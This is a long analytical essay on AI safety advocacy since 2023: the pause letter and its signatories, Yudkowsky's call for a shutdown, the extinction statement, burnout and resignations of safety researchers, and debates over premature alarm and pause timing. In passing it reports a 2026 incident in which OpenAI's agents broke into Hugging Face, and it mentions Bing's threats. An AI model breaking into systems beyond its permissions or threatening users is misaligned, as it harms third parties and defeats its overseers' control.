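Struckman and Kupiec, two students at MIT, asked early signatories what they had meant by signing. They wrote to the first hundred whose email addresses were public and to nearly every early signatory from MIT. They sent 143 emails and got 37 contributions, 21 through spoken interviews and the rest through online forms. They wrote the paper for a university course, and nobody had peer-reviewed it. They acknowledged that their sample was very small and biased. They also let interviewees approve how the paper represented them, which helps accuracy but may have softened awkward answers.

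Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and several doubted that a pause was the right step. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Another signatory had not read the whole letter. Most of them also did not expect the kind of catastrophe that parts of the letter described. They worried about misinformation, people growing attached to chatbots, job losses, and a few companies gaining too much power. But they all believed that companies were developing AI too fast.

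Some of the letter's signatories wanted to help the developers, while others were addressing politicians or the public. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, thought the companies had no wish to destroy the world but could not trust one another to stop. Peter Reiner, who works on the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter would help a cautious company justify slowing down. But Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anyone close to building artificial general intelligence would let a group of researchers stop them. The roboticist Alan Winfield expected change to come from regulators rather than from a thousand signatures.

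A few respondents wanted to go much further than the institute. James Koppel thought that developing anything more powerful than GPT-4 was unsafe and not worth even a 1 per cent chance of extinction. Although Vardi had objections to the text, he was one of three respondents who raised the possibility of regulating advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons.

A signature on the letter is poor evidence that someone shared the AI safety community's fears, and worse evidence that they expected transformative AI soon. The signatories were a much broader group, who disliked the pace of development for different reasons. That breadth made the letter more impressive to newspaper readers, but it also meant that many signatories were not particularly committed to its demands.

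### What the organisers expected

Six months later, Tegmark discussed the letter in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), an interview for the news site Semafor. He said his key goal had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down. He said he had never expected an immediate pause, and that the size of the public response had overwhelmed him.

Other prominent supporters gave similar accounts. Fortune (2023) reported in June that Musk "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" and had wanted to put his view on record. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and the Future of Life Institute, said in the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) that he had wanted to make experts' growing fears known and see how people responded.

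These recollections may be unreliable. By June, and certainly by September, it was clear that the companies weren't going to pause, and people whose demands have failed are tempted to remember wanting something else. The institute's staff had described their aim differently at the time. In the FAQs, two days after the letter became public, they said their "central hope" was that the racing companies would pause and work out together how to proceed more safely. They believed that the companies would like a pause but felt unable to stop alone.

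Still, the interviews support Tegmark on what people expected, as distinct from what they hoped for. Struckman and Kupiec held most of them in late April and early May 2023, when a pause was still possible in principle, yet almost nobody they interviewed was counting on one. The interviewees were signatories rather than organisers, so their answers cannot settle what Tegmark himself thought. My best reading of the record is that the institute wanted a halt, thought it unlikely, and expected the demand to be useful anyway, so it would be too strong to call him a cynic.

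People can judge the letter by at least three aims. The first is to halt the largest training runs, partly to buy time for regulation. Russell described this aim to the World Economic Forum, arguing that AI was moving fast and governments slowly, and that many people had mistaken the letter for a ban on AI research. The second is to have more people hear about the danger. The third, which Tegmark emphasised, is to make the danger a legitimate topic, so that a scientist or senator can raise it without looking foolish.

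The Future of Life Institute's *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later* admitted that the pause had "never materialized" and that the race between companies had, if anything, intensified. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, complained that six months of talk and photo opportunities had produced no new laws.

The letter got attention. Tegmark pointed to Senate hearings, to politicians who suddenly felt comfortable asking about the subject, and to a poll in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause. It is hard to tell how much of this the letter caused. The institute credited it with starting the global conversation about AI risk, but Bing's threats, GPT-4's release and Yudkowsky's interviews all fell within a few weeks of it. According to the institute's FAQs, another group asked the American consumer regulator to stop new GPT releases that same week. The best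 direct evidence in the FAQs is of a smaller influence. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science, used the letter to urge its member states to move faster on ethical principles for AI.

### Yudkowsky asks for a shutdown

Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter. He thought a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but he also thought the institute had understated the danger and asked for too little. *TIME* published his reply, "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down", on 29 March, the day the letter became public, so he had probably seen it in advance.

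Futurism quoted him calling on governments to close all the large clusters of graphics chips on which companies train AI and to stop the large training runs. They would then set a worldwide ceiling on computing power, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. Countries would enforce this by treaty and would have to be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike. He also wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if preventing large training runs required it.

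Of the three aims, Yudkowsky's was an actual halt. He argued that readers new to the danger deserved an honest account of what it would take to stop it, and that politicians would agree to something so drastic only if they understood that their own children would die otherwise. This was a large change, since he had recently treated alignment mainly as a technical problem. He wrote "There is just nothing else left" in a later exchange on LessWrong, where he denied having become optimistic about politics.

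The article reached people who would not have read LessWrong. A reporter brought it up at a White House press briefing. MIRI lists interviews Yudkowsky gave that spring to the podcasters Lex Fridman and Dwarkesh Patel. He also gave a TED talk and appeared on a podcast hosted by Dan Crenshaw, a Republican congressman. According to TIME's profile of him, he became slightly more hopeful as the subject entered the mainstream, but still put the chance of extinction at 99 per cent.

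Community readers were divided. One, on the EA Forum, was alarmed that a member as prominent as Yudkowsky wanted governments to commit to military strikes, even against nuclear powers, and took it as a reason to be much more careful about extreme acts with good intentions. A LessWrong reader began to distrust his public statements with this article, which they found overconfident and likely to mislead the public. Another defended him, arguing that any treaty needs enforcement and that he had at least been open about what enforcement involves. That reader still opposed the treaty, and had signed none of the letters, because they expected only the most ethical developers to comply.

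### Geoffrey Hinton and PauseAI

Geoffrey Hinton was harder to dismiss as an outsider, because he had done much of the early work on neural networks, the technique behind ChatGPT, and had worked at Google for a decade. On 1 May, the *New York Times* reported that he had resigned, aged 75, to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had not signed the pause letter because he did not want to criticise Google or other companies while he still worked at Google.

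Unlike Yudkowsky and the institute, Hinton made no demand. On the day of the report, he wrote that Google had acted very responsibly. His warning was newsworthy because he had changed his mind about how soon AI could become smarter than people, which he had previously thought was 30 to 50 years away or more. He was not a member of the AI safety community, so his resignation was not part of its mobilization. It still helped the community because he had reached a similar worry after a career spent building the technology.

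PauseAI came from even further outside the established organisations. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded it in the Netherlands that spring and put his job on hold to run it. Its members went further than the institute and called for an international halt to the training of the most powerful systems until someone knew how to build them safely. In May a small group of them protested outside Microsoft's office in Brussels. Such a protest needed very little money and no famous names, which is probably why Meindertsma could begin within weeks of the letter. PauseAI has since become an international organisation that lobbies for a treaty.

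### An argument about tone

Some people who thought the danger was extreme disliked the way others were raising the alarm. The fullest statement of this view is *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023) by Andrew Critch, who had worked at MIRI and co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality. Critch asked for empathy, but he also expected artificial general intelligence within ten years and put humanity's chance of surviving the next fifty at about 20 per cent. He had signed the pause letter early and promoted it.

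Critch thought people were vilifying OpenAI too much. He argued that the company had given the public something concrete to discuss by releasing ChatGPT, and that its leaders had talked openly about the risk of extinction, including to Congress. In his view, critics targeted OpenAI because its products and statements were the easiest to find. He expected other companies to learn from this to keep quiet, which would leave the world knowing less about the danger.

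He was much harsher about Microsoft. He called its release of AI models reckless and wanted regulators to ban it from training large models. His plea for OpenAI therefore depended on his judgment that OpenAI in particular had been honest, and anyone who doubted that would have little reason to accept the rest of the argument.

Critch's main example of the harm done by hostility was Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist at Meta. Critch recalled that between about 2015 and 2020, many AI safety advocates had been "incredibly rude" to LeCun, online and in private. He thought LeCun's public arguments about AI risk had since become much worse, and he held those advocates partly responsible. He feared the same would happen with Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. This account rests on Critch's memory, and LeCun may simply have disagreed with the advocates more as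 the subject grew more important. Critch also objected to treating bias and unemployment as distractions from extinction, because he thought people would need to trust one another to deal with either kind of problem.

He considered late May a bad time for protests because AI companies were moving towards acknowledging the risk of extinction, and he thought a protest would punish them for it. He still defended people's right to protest and did not want to talk anyone out of it. Others worried that a pause might be worth more later, or that the public would stop listening after a false alarm. One supporter of the pause letter thought a pause by only a few companies would probably have done harm.

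### One sentence on extinction

Within days of Critch's post, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement that made reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published it on 30 May. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that it had more than 350 signatures, including Hinton's.

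The Center for AI Safety's statement called for no specific action. In a short introduction, the center explained that it wanted to make the most severe risks easier to discuss and to show how many experts took them seriously. The Future of Life Institute had also sought to make these concerns legitimate, but it had attached a demand for a halt. Dropping that demand let the center recruit leaders of the companies the institute had asked to stop. It also meant that signing committed them to nothing, so Altman could sign and still approve a larger training run.

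Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, accused "the AI bros" of shouting about a monster to distract people from what they were already doing, such as taking data and using enormous amounts of energy. Two months earlier, the institute's pause letter had cited one of her papers as evidence of the risks. Goudarzi asked why companies would keep releasing and improving a technology that so worried their own leaders, and suggested that they put the brakes on if they meant it. Rachel Bronson, the chief executive of Goudarzi's magazine, had signed the pause letter.

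## Burnout and departures: what was reported and how reliable it is

Only some of the people said to have burned out in these years had done so in the strict sense of lastingly losing the ability to work well. Months of strain had exhausted them. Others despaired about the outcome of AI development, which is painful but often doesn't stop people from working. A few well-known people left their jobs because they disagreed with their employers.

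People can easily mistake a resignation over a disagreement for burnout, because resignations come with names, dates and public letters, while exhaustion usually leaves no record. A researcher who quits in protest may be working harder than ever at a rival company six months later, in which case it would be wrong to count her as burned out by an intense period of work.

### Exhaustion before and after ChatGPT

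People in AI were burning out before ChatGPT. *Responsible AI has a burnout problem* (Heikkilä, 2022), published four weeks before ChatGPT's release, described the experience of Margaret Mitchell, who founded and co-led Google's Ethical AI team. After two years at Google, Mitchell began having regular breakdowns, which had never happened to her before. She realized she was burnt out only after talking to a therapist, and she took medical leave. Heikkilä reported that Mitchell was far from alone.

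Mitchell worked in AI ethics, which deals mostly with the harm that existing systems do, so her case is weak evidence about people who feared extinction. It does show that trying to restrain a technology company from the inside can wear someone out even if they don't believe in crunch time. It also shows why burnout and departures should be counted separately, since her burnout led to a period of leave, but she left the company because Google dismissed her in 2021, during a public dispute over its treatment of her colleague Timnit Gebru.

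The best early witness from the AI safety community is Anna Salamon, who knew many of its members. In July 2022, in the discussion of her LessWrong post on emergencies, she wrote that she saw burnout more often than she thought was optimal for helping with AI risk. She used "burnout" to mean people working hard at the expense of their long-term resources and capacities, and she wasn't sure why it was happening.

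A reader blamed the burnout on bad working conditions, with a lot of pressure and little power, management or money. The reader had also seen people burn out after acting on an empty promise of support and community. Salamon liked this explanation. She had sometimes heard people argue that managers shouldn't spend time improving bad conditions because AI risk was an emergency. She also suspected that some people avoided finding out whether the promised community existed because hoping for it made them work more, but she admitted that this was hard to check.

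Salamon gave no numbers, and her definition of burnout is broad enough to include people who were using up their reserves but could still work well. She was judging how much burnout she saw, and did not claim that it had risen. Still, all the burnout she saw came before ChatGPT, though the alarm of that April might have caused some of it.

In April 2023, Nathan Lambert, a machine learning researcher then at the AI company Hugging Face, wrote in Interconnects' *Behind the curtain* (2023) that everyone seemed "extremely motivated and extremely close to burning out". He included himself, saying he swung between the most motivated he had ever been and some of the closest he had come to burning out.

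Lambert was describing AI work in general, and most of the pressures he listed came from competition. Companies announced new models and products almost daily. Graduate students competed with investor-funded start-ups, and established professors were ready to leave research and found companies. Teams wanted to be first or best, so a rival's release could make them drop a project they had worked on for months. Managers struggled to make plans that would survive the next big release.

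At one point in his account, Lambert says he had only just begun to accept that AI safety was a real problem when it became a public one, and that being pushed straight into the public side of it was exhausting. He thought everyone from theoretical safety researchers to people working on fairness had just received the biggest call to arms of their careers. Answering it meant dealing with people from outside AI research and replying to criticism, which he found very tiring.

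Lambert's evidence was his own acquaintances, who were close to burning out when he wrote. He did not report how many of them later did, and he did not claim that safety researchers were worse off than anyone else. If people racing to build chatbots were about as strained as people trying to make them safe, fear of extinction isn't needed to explain much of the strain that spring.

### Despair about the outcome

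Despair is better documented than exhaustion, partly because LessWrong users discussed it as a problem to solve. "Mental Health and the Alignment Problem: A Compilation of Resources" (Scammell and DivineMango, 2022) gathered their advice. The first edition appeared in April 2022, after Yudkowsky's dignity post prompted many people to describe how they coped with the prospect of doom. A second edition followed in April 2023, because the editors thought the past year's large leaps in AI capabilities had made the resources "more important than ever".

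The edition that appeared just after GPT-4 was an expanded response to a demand that was already a year old. The demand came from people who believed that humanity might not survive and wanted to know how to live with that belief, a need that shorter working hours would not have met. Scammell and DivineMango hoped to help them reach a kind of wellbeing that would last even if the chance of solving alignment fell to zero.

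Contributors disagreed about how to cope. Duncan Sabien suggested judging yourself by whether you did your best, so that even a terrible outcome could not destroy your sense of who you are. John Wentworth thought that a frightening and apparently impossible problem was the kind worth choosing. Another user, Justis, argued that people should treat a small risk of an AI catastrophe like the risk of a car crash and go on planning their lives. His advice depended on the near-term risk being fairly small, so it didn't help readers who accepted Yudkowsky's higher estimates.

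Valentine gave the most provocative advice. He argued that much of the talk about AI risk on LessWrong was an addictive use of intense thought to cover up pain. He told people that if their bodies were in a state of emergency about something that rushing around could not fix, they were not seeing reality accurately. The editors warned that his post was controversial and recommended it for people who really needed a way out.

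Of the 14 entries on how to face the alignment problem, only two are mainly about what people were giving up for their work. One is Salamon's post. In the other, a researcher called Tsvi pleaded with people not to abandon intellectual play for tasks that seemed more relevant to alignment. The rest are mostly about fear, grief and determination.

The compilation is good evidence that people wanted help with despair, but it is poor evidence that they could no longer work. Some contributors treated despair as a source of energy. Nate Soares, for example, told readers to take it as a sign that there was something worth saving. The list also doesn't show how many people needed help, since two volunteers can compile one for a few dozen readers or for thousands.

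### What the surveys measured

Surveys should show how common burnout was better than anecdotes do, and effective altruists have run several about mental health. The earliest is from 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT. *EA Mental Health Survey Results and Analysis* reports that the survey's 303 respondents had worked 16,737 hours in the previous two weeks and lost 1,758 hours of work to mental illness, or about one hour for every ten worked.

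In the next survey, which ran in stages from March 2021 to January 2022, the organisers asked people what they could use support with. *2021 EA Mental Health Survey Results* reports that 158 of the 322 people who answered this question (49.1 per cent) chose burnout. More chose anxiety and depression. The organisers were looking for people who were struggling with their mental health, and they removed four respondents who said they were not, so the share of all effective altruists who wanted help with burnout was presumably lower.

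A third survey was almost ideally timed to catch any effect of ChatGPT. Jennings, Grossmann and Farkas designed the questionnaire for *2023 EA Mental Health and Productivity Survey Results* (2023) in December 2022, and Jennings wrote up the results the following May and June. About 187 people took part. On average, they worked nearly 15 hours a week less than they had planned, and 55 per cent struggled with concentration, but the write-up gives no figure for burnout. Jennings and her colleagues also warned that they could not say how common any problem was in the wider community, because they had advertised heavily to people interested in mental health and productivity.

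The most relevant results, from 2026, come from a survey by Clearer Thinking, which makes psychological tools and research available to the public. It posted an open invitation on the EA Forum to anyone who worked, or had worked, on high-impact problems, including climate change, animal welfare and global health as well as AI safety. Clearer Thinking's founder, Spencer Greenberg, presented the results on the 80,000 Hours podcast, in an interview that Rodriguez (2026) recorded in June. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, most of them aged 25 to 45 and with less than ten years in their field.

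| Survey | Who answered | What they were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EA Mental Health Survey Results and Analysis*, 2018 | 303 effective altruists | Hours lost to mental illness in two weeks | 1,758 lost, 16,737 worked |
| *2021 EA Mental Health Survey Results* | 322 effective altruists, recruited because they were struggling | What they could use support with | 49.1% chose burnout |
| Jennings, Grossmann and Farkas, 2023 | About 187 effective altruists, many already interested in mental health | What they struggled with, and hours planned and worked | Nearly 15 hours a week below plan |
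| Clearer Thinking, 2026 | 60 to 110 people in several high-impact fields | Which psychological challenges they faced | 59% reported some burnout |

The burnout figures of 49 per cent in 2021 and 59 per cent in 2026 are not directly comparable, because different groups were answering different questions. People in 2021 were choosing what they wanted help with at the time, while people in 2026 were reporting any experience of burnout in connection with their work. None of the four surveys has a usable baseline for burnout from before ChatGPT, so they cannot establish whether it rose, or by how much.

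There is also no known comparison of effective altruists with people outside the movement of similar age, nationality and education, according to the EA Forum post *Positive effects of EA on mental health*.

Taken alone, the 2026 results suggest widespread strain. The median respondent reported six psychological challenges. Difficulty switching off after work was the most common, at 68 per cent. Just over half thought these challenges hurt their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45 per cent had considered cutting back or leaving. But few respondents appeared to have a depressive or anxiety disorder.

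Greenberg noted that people can use "burnout" to mean anything from a loss of motivation to being too stressed to function. The 59 per cent therefore includes some people who had a bad month and others who could not work for a year. Among people who had considered leaving, the percentage does not separate those who were still considering it, those who had decided to stay and those who had already left.

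Hazell (2026), in *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem*, gave the sample size as 80 and argued that the rates were high even after allowing for self-selection. He assumed that the AI safety workers in the sample were similar to the other respondents, but said he had not checked this. A random sample of 80 would give the burnout figure a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. Self-selection could easily cause a larger error. If people who had experienced burnout were twice as likely to fill in the questionnaire, the true share would be about 42 per cent.

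Hazell's respondents were about twice as likely to report burnout as hopelessness, although a reader of the advice on LessWrong would get the impression that hopelessness was more common. Only 29 per cent reported hopelessness or depression, and 22 per cent reported fear of death.

Hazell also asked Fable 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, how much work the field was losing to poor mental health. Its estimate was 6 to 7 per cent of total output, with a range of about 3 to 13. Hazell had only skimmed the model's reasoning, and guessed that the real loss was larger. The estimate deserves little weight, but it is no higher than the share of hours that effective altruists reported losing in 2018.

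### Whether AI risk caused the strain

Readers of Hazell's post disagreed about the cause. One used a chatbot to help find surveys of young academics for comparison. In *Nature*'s international survey of postdoctoral researchers, 51 per cent had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns, slightly more than the 45 per cent in Clearer Thinking's sample who had considered leaving or cutting back. The reader suspected that people in AI safety were flattered by the idea that they suffered because their work was so important, and suggested that the cause might just be long hours, uncertain careers and competitive colleagues.

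Another reader objected that academia is notorious for low pay and insecure jobs, while AI safety is well funded. If people in AI safety are just as unhappy without those problems, the subject itself may be hurting them.

But many people in AI safety also have insecure jobs. The first reader cited a 2025 estimate of about 1,100 full-time workers at organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety. People who run training programmes expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowships in 2026, many lasting a few months. Newcomers therefore spend much of their time applying for the next grant or post. I think these numbers support the first reader, though they describe the field in 2026, not the much smaller one of 2023.

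There is some direct testimony that the subject of the work contributes to burnout too. Therapists who treat people working on existential risk told Rodriguez that some patients live in a constant, low-level state of emergency, compulsively checking the news and feeling unable to slow down. Clarity is Courage's *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* gives a similar explanation. Its writer spent the summer of 2026 at Constellation, a San Francisco Bay Area workplace shared by many AI safety organisations, and saw a fair amount of burnout there. A senior programme manager suggested that people in this field can burn out without working the longest hours, because the moral stakes give them a reason never to stop.

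If the manager is right, long hours are a poor indicator of burnout, so Karnofsky's report that his hours had not gone up is weak evidence about how strained other people were.

The same writer also heard complaints about ordinary management. Some senior people were reportedly impressive in a crisis but much less reliable the rest of the time, and junior staff had to guess what these people wanted. Salamon and her reader had described something similar four years earlier. Bad management that people excuse by appealing to an emergency could have caused burnout both before and after ChatGPT, and a belief in crunch time would make the excuse more persuasive.

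### Departures from OpenAI

The best-known count of departures comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI in 2022, worked on governance there and quit in April 2024. That August, he said that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence at the company and only about 16 were left (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). This is one former employee's estimate, made four months after he left, though he still had friends at the company.

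Goldman named ten people besides Kokotajlo who had left, including Sutskever, Leike and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. They make up most of the drop of about 14, so the number of departures is believable. The starting figure of 30 is less certain. The Superalignment team alone still had about 25 people at its end, so 30 looks low for the whole company unless Kokotajlo was using a narrow definition. If the starting number was higher, the same departures would be a smaller share. The estimate also leaves out anyone OpenAI hired to replace them.

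Kokotajlo described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up". The reasons he gave were about OpenAI, though the phrase can sound like burnout out of context. He thought the company was fairly close to building artificial general intelligence and was not ready for the consequences. He also described a chilling effect on staff who wanted to publish research on the risks, and the growing influence of communications and lobbying staff.

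He had started to consider leaving before the board tried to remove Altman in November 2023. When Altman returned and three board members who cared about safety lost their seats, that "sort of sealed the deal". His main regret was not leaving sooner. He could not speak for everyone else who resigned, but he suspected many shared his view.

Leike's reasons were similar. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) quotes posts in which he wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time, until the disagreement reached a breaking point. He did not say that he had reached a breaking point himself. He thought that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

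Steven Adler's departure is harder to classify. He left OpenAI in late 2024 after four years and announced his departure in January 2025. He had led safety work on product launches and possible future systems. He called the race to build artificial general intelligence a very risky gamble and said he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development. When he thought about raising a family or saving for retirement, he wondered whether humanity would last that long.

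Adler expressed despair, or at least fear, and disagreed with how the whole industry was behaving. He blamed the race, in which even a responsible company feels pushed to speed up because others may cut corners. In the posts that Nolan quoted, Adler did not say that he was exhausted or clearly say that he left because of fear. He did not immediately reply to her request for more details.

Leike, Kokotajlo and Adler all kept working on AI risk. Leike joined Anthropic the same month he left OpenAI and led alignment research there. Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development, and Adler became an independent writer on AI safety. Schulman also joined Anthropic, but he said publicly that he wanted to focus on alignment and that OpenAI had supported such research. Counting everyone on Goldman's list as having left over a disagreement would therefore give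 too high a number.

So the field lost very little labour through these departures, but OpenAI lost experienced safety staff, and the people who left lost most of their influence over what OpenAI did next. If the important decisions were going to be made inside OpenAI, this was a serious loss, but it differed from burnout in that rest would not have prevented it.

### The resignations of February 2026

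Two years later, another group of resignations produced similar headlines. On 9 February 2026, Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, announced his resignation and shared a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) noted that he gave no specific reason for leaving. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, which suggests some disappointment, but he did not name a decision he objected to.

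Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned the same week in an essay for the *New York Times*. Her objections were much more specific, and concerned the company's plans for advertising and the possibility that ChatGPT would manipulate its users. Two co-founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also left within 24 hours of each other. *Entrepreneur* grouped them with the worried researchers but reported no safety concern from either.

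Hitzig's resignation fits the 2024 pattern of leaving over a disagreement with an employer. Her disagreement was about how to make money from a product people already used, while Kokotajlo's was about whether OpenAI was ready for artificial general intelligence. Sharma's quoted words are consistent with despair, disagreement or simply having had enough. None of the four is known to have blamed exhaustion. Anything that happened in February 2026 would also be hard to trace to a sprint in the spring of 2023.

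Journalists cover resignations like these because the companies are famous and the letters are quotable. The news therefore covers nearly every senior researcher who leaves OpenAI with a warning, but almost nobody who leaves a small non-profit because of burnout. Journalists also repeat one another's numbers, as Nolan did with Kokotajlo's estimate five months after Goldman published it.

### People who left quietly

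Burnt-out people have little energy for writing posts. They may also want another job in the field, and an account of a breakdown could put off an employer. Some will have stopped reading the forums where Clearer Thinking and others looked for respondents. Clearer Thinking did invite people who had left, which helps, but only those who saw the invitation could respond.

The writer at Constellation pointed out that programmes can easily count applications, completed fellowships and new jobs, but seldom track what happens later. Someone who leaves after six months can still count as a success. One of Hazell's readers cited a figure from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, that about 80 per cent of its alumni still work in the field. The figure doesn't show why the other fifth don't. Some may never have found a job, since about 17 per cent were unemployed in one group of 18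 that MATS followed for five months after its extension programme.

The clearest case of burnout followed by departure is that of a resident at Constellation in the summer of 2026, whose name nobody has published. The resident arrived with good connections in AI safety and was fairly sure of making a major life change to work in the field. They already found it hard to separate work from private life, and in the Bay Area their colleagues discussed AI over lunch and their housemates worked on it too. According to Clarity is Courage, the resident burned out quickly, moved back towards a more conventional career, and gave up some of the AI safety work they had been doing before they arrived.

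## The view that the alarm came too early

The work people gave up in 2023, and the exhaustion some reported, would be easier to justify if crunch time had begun. Several people who took the danger seriously doubted that it had, or feared that acting so early would make it harder to act later. They objected mainly to public alarm and to living in a permanent emergency, and said little against pivots.

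### Crying wolf

The argument about credibility appeared on the EA Forum in June 2023, soon after the heads of the leading AI companies signed the statement on extinction. It starts from a forecast that AI capable of causing extinction is probably more than ten years away, and perhaps 20 or 30. Such AI could come sooner, and even a small chance of that justifies precautions. But journalists struggle to convey this uncertainty, so the public hears that disaster is close.

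Famous scientists have signed statements about AI risks and political leaders have promised to look into them, which puts their reputations at stake. If by 2028 AI has brought large benefits and roughly the everyday harms that AI ethics researchers predicted, but nothing near a catastrophe, the warnings of 2023 will look silly. The most dangerous period could be only just beginning then, and the politicians whose help matters most would remember being embarrassed.

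This was mainly a caution, and its author accepted that an early alarm might still prove necessary, since recruiting researchers, writing regulation and negotiating international agreements could take decades. The author advised saying openly that the danger might be over a decade away, and no longer acting as if the public debate had been won for good.

A reader replied that a decade of impressive AI would not look like a false alarm. Even if transformative AI were 20 or 30 years away, AI would be doing remarkable things in 2033, and most people would expect more to follow. The author thought this likely enough to be a strong counter-argument. Another reader disagreed, arguing that impressive products mostly teach people that AI is useful and seems harmless. In that world, critics would accuse the "doomers" of having held back something wonderful.

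Well before 2028, critics were saying that the alarm had come too early. Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, told a panel that people were starting to discount the warnings because companies kept releasing systems without the world ending. Defenders answer that the critics rarely name a prediction that failed. The pause letter, the extinction statement and Yudkowsky's *TIME* article gave no date for a catastrophe, and Hinton's range of 5 to 20 years cannot be proved wrong before 2043. Some advocates were less careful. In 2023 The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, proposed strict controls on models trained with as few as 10^23 computing operations, although Meta had already released a model above that level.

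The defenders are right about the wording of the main warnings, but the EA Forum argument was about the impression those warnings left. Someone who concluded from a news report that disaster was a few years away is unlikely to go back and check the wording.

Critics outside the community make a harsher version of the argument. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus says that claims that artificial general intelligence is near have made governments covet the technology, and he fears that nobody will listen when it does arrive. He had signed the pause letter himself, so he evidently objects more to the forecasts than to warnings in general. One reader of the LessWrong post *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor* wished that someone prominent would publicly predict a long wait while agreeing that superintelligence would be deadly, so that somebody would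 still have credibility if predictions of a short wait failed. But the reader wasn't sure that credibility works like this.

Dario Amodei, who signed the extinction statement, is the most senior person to claim that a backlash has happened. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) wrote that some of the least sensible voices had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, which made a backlash inevitable. He said that by 2025 and 2026 the opportunities of AI were driving many political decisions, although the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that he also criticized the new enthusiasm because he thought it ignored many of the threats.

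In Amodei's account, as in the scenario from June 2023, attention fades while the danger grows. But he blames quasi-religious language and extreme demands that lacked evidence, whereas the EA Forum argument was that even sober warnings would backfire if the wait was long. Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objected that Amodei was using "doomerism" as a slur and blaming the backlash on people who were trying to prevent a disaster. Amodei runs a company that strict rules would restrain, and American politics changed for many other reasons between 2023 and 2025. So his essay is poor evidence that the warnings caused political interest in AI risk to fall, though it is good evidence that interest fell.

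The loss of interest may not have lasted either. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a 2026 post, describes a pause or slowdown as pretty likely after a string of incidents, above all one in July when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. This is one writer's impression of the mood, but if it is accurate, any credibility the community lost in 2023 did not stop people from taking the risk seriously after those incidents.

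### Using up a pause too soon

A demand for a pause can also come too early if the world will tolerate only a limited amount of pausing. Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, has usually thought of the problem as one of having "limited chips to spend on pausing" and choosing the best time to spend them.

The case for waiting is that time is more useful near the end, partly because researchers will have more powerful models to study, as Tyre had expected. *Slowing AI* adds that they will have a better idea of what the dangerous systems will look like, and that a company can't do the extra work of making a critical model safe until that model exists.

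In September 2023, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on the EA Forum about pausing AI development. Scott Alexander summarised it in *Pause For Thought*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Everyone involved thought AI was dangerous, and many had signed the pause letter, but the organisers couldn't find anyone to defend the six-month pause it asked for.

One reason was that the pause might delay nothing, since companies would probably need more than six months to prepare their next big training runs anyway. If it did cause a delay, chips would keep improving in the meantime, creating a "compute overhang" that would let companies make one sudden jump when the pause ended. Gradual progress seems safer because it lets developers find and fix faults in weaker systems first. The most careful companies would also be the most likely to pause, and would lose ground to the others.

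Some participants preferred what Alexander calls a "surgical pause", in which the leading developers would stop just before they built dangerous AI, for slightly less time than their lead over their rivals. If Western companies were two years ahead of China, they could stop for almost two years and still be ahead. But nobody may know when dangerous AI is about to arrive or how large the lead is. Under a related proposal, companies would stop when tests showed that a model had a specified dangerous ability.

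Other participants opposed a pause at any date, not just in 2023. Nora Belrose, in *AI pause will likely backfire*, opposed even a global pause, partly because a government strong enough to enforce one might become a permanent tyranny. Matthew Barnett worried that a pause would be hard to end, since supposedly temporary bans, such as the one on nuclear tests above ground, have become permanent. If he is right, the world is less likely to run out of time for pausing than Davidson's argument about chips implies.

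*Slowing AI* argues that slowing AI development now largely doesn't reduce the ability to slow it later. Government rules that slow dangerous AI would make similar rules more likely in the future. The exception is a company's lead, which the company can use only once. For example, a temporary ban on training runs above 10^25 operations would stop only the leading companies and let the rest catch up, leaving the leaders less room to slow down when it mattered more.

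The case for waiting is strong for technical leads, but political openings can't be saved for later in the same way. A senator willing to hold a hearing in 2023 may have lost interest or been voted out by 2028, whether or not anyone took up her offer.

Katja Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, argues against waiting in *AI pause* (2026). She doubts that governments could halt development at the exact moment someone decides it is necessary. She thinks people about to take the most important action in the world shouldn't be trying it for the first time. She also thinks many people don't support a pause because they assume it is impossible, and that a successful one would show them otherwise.

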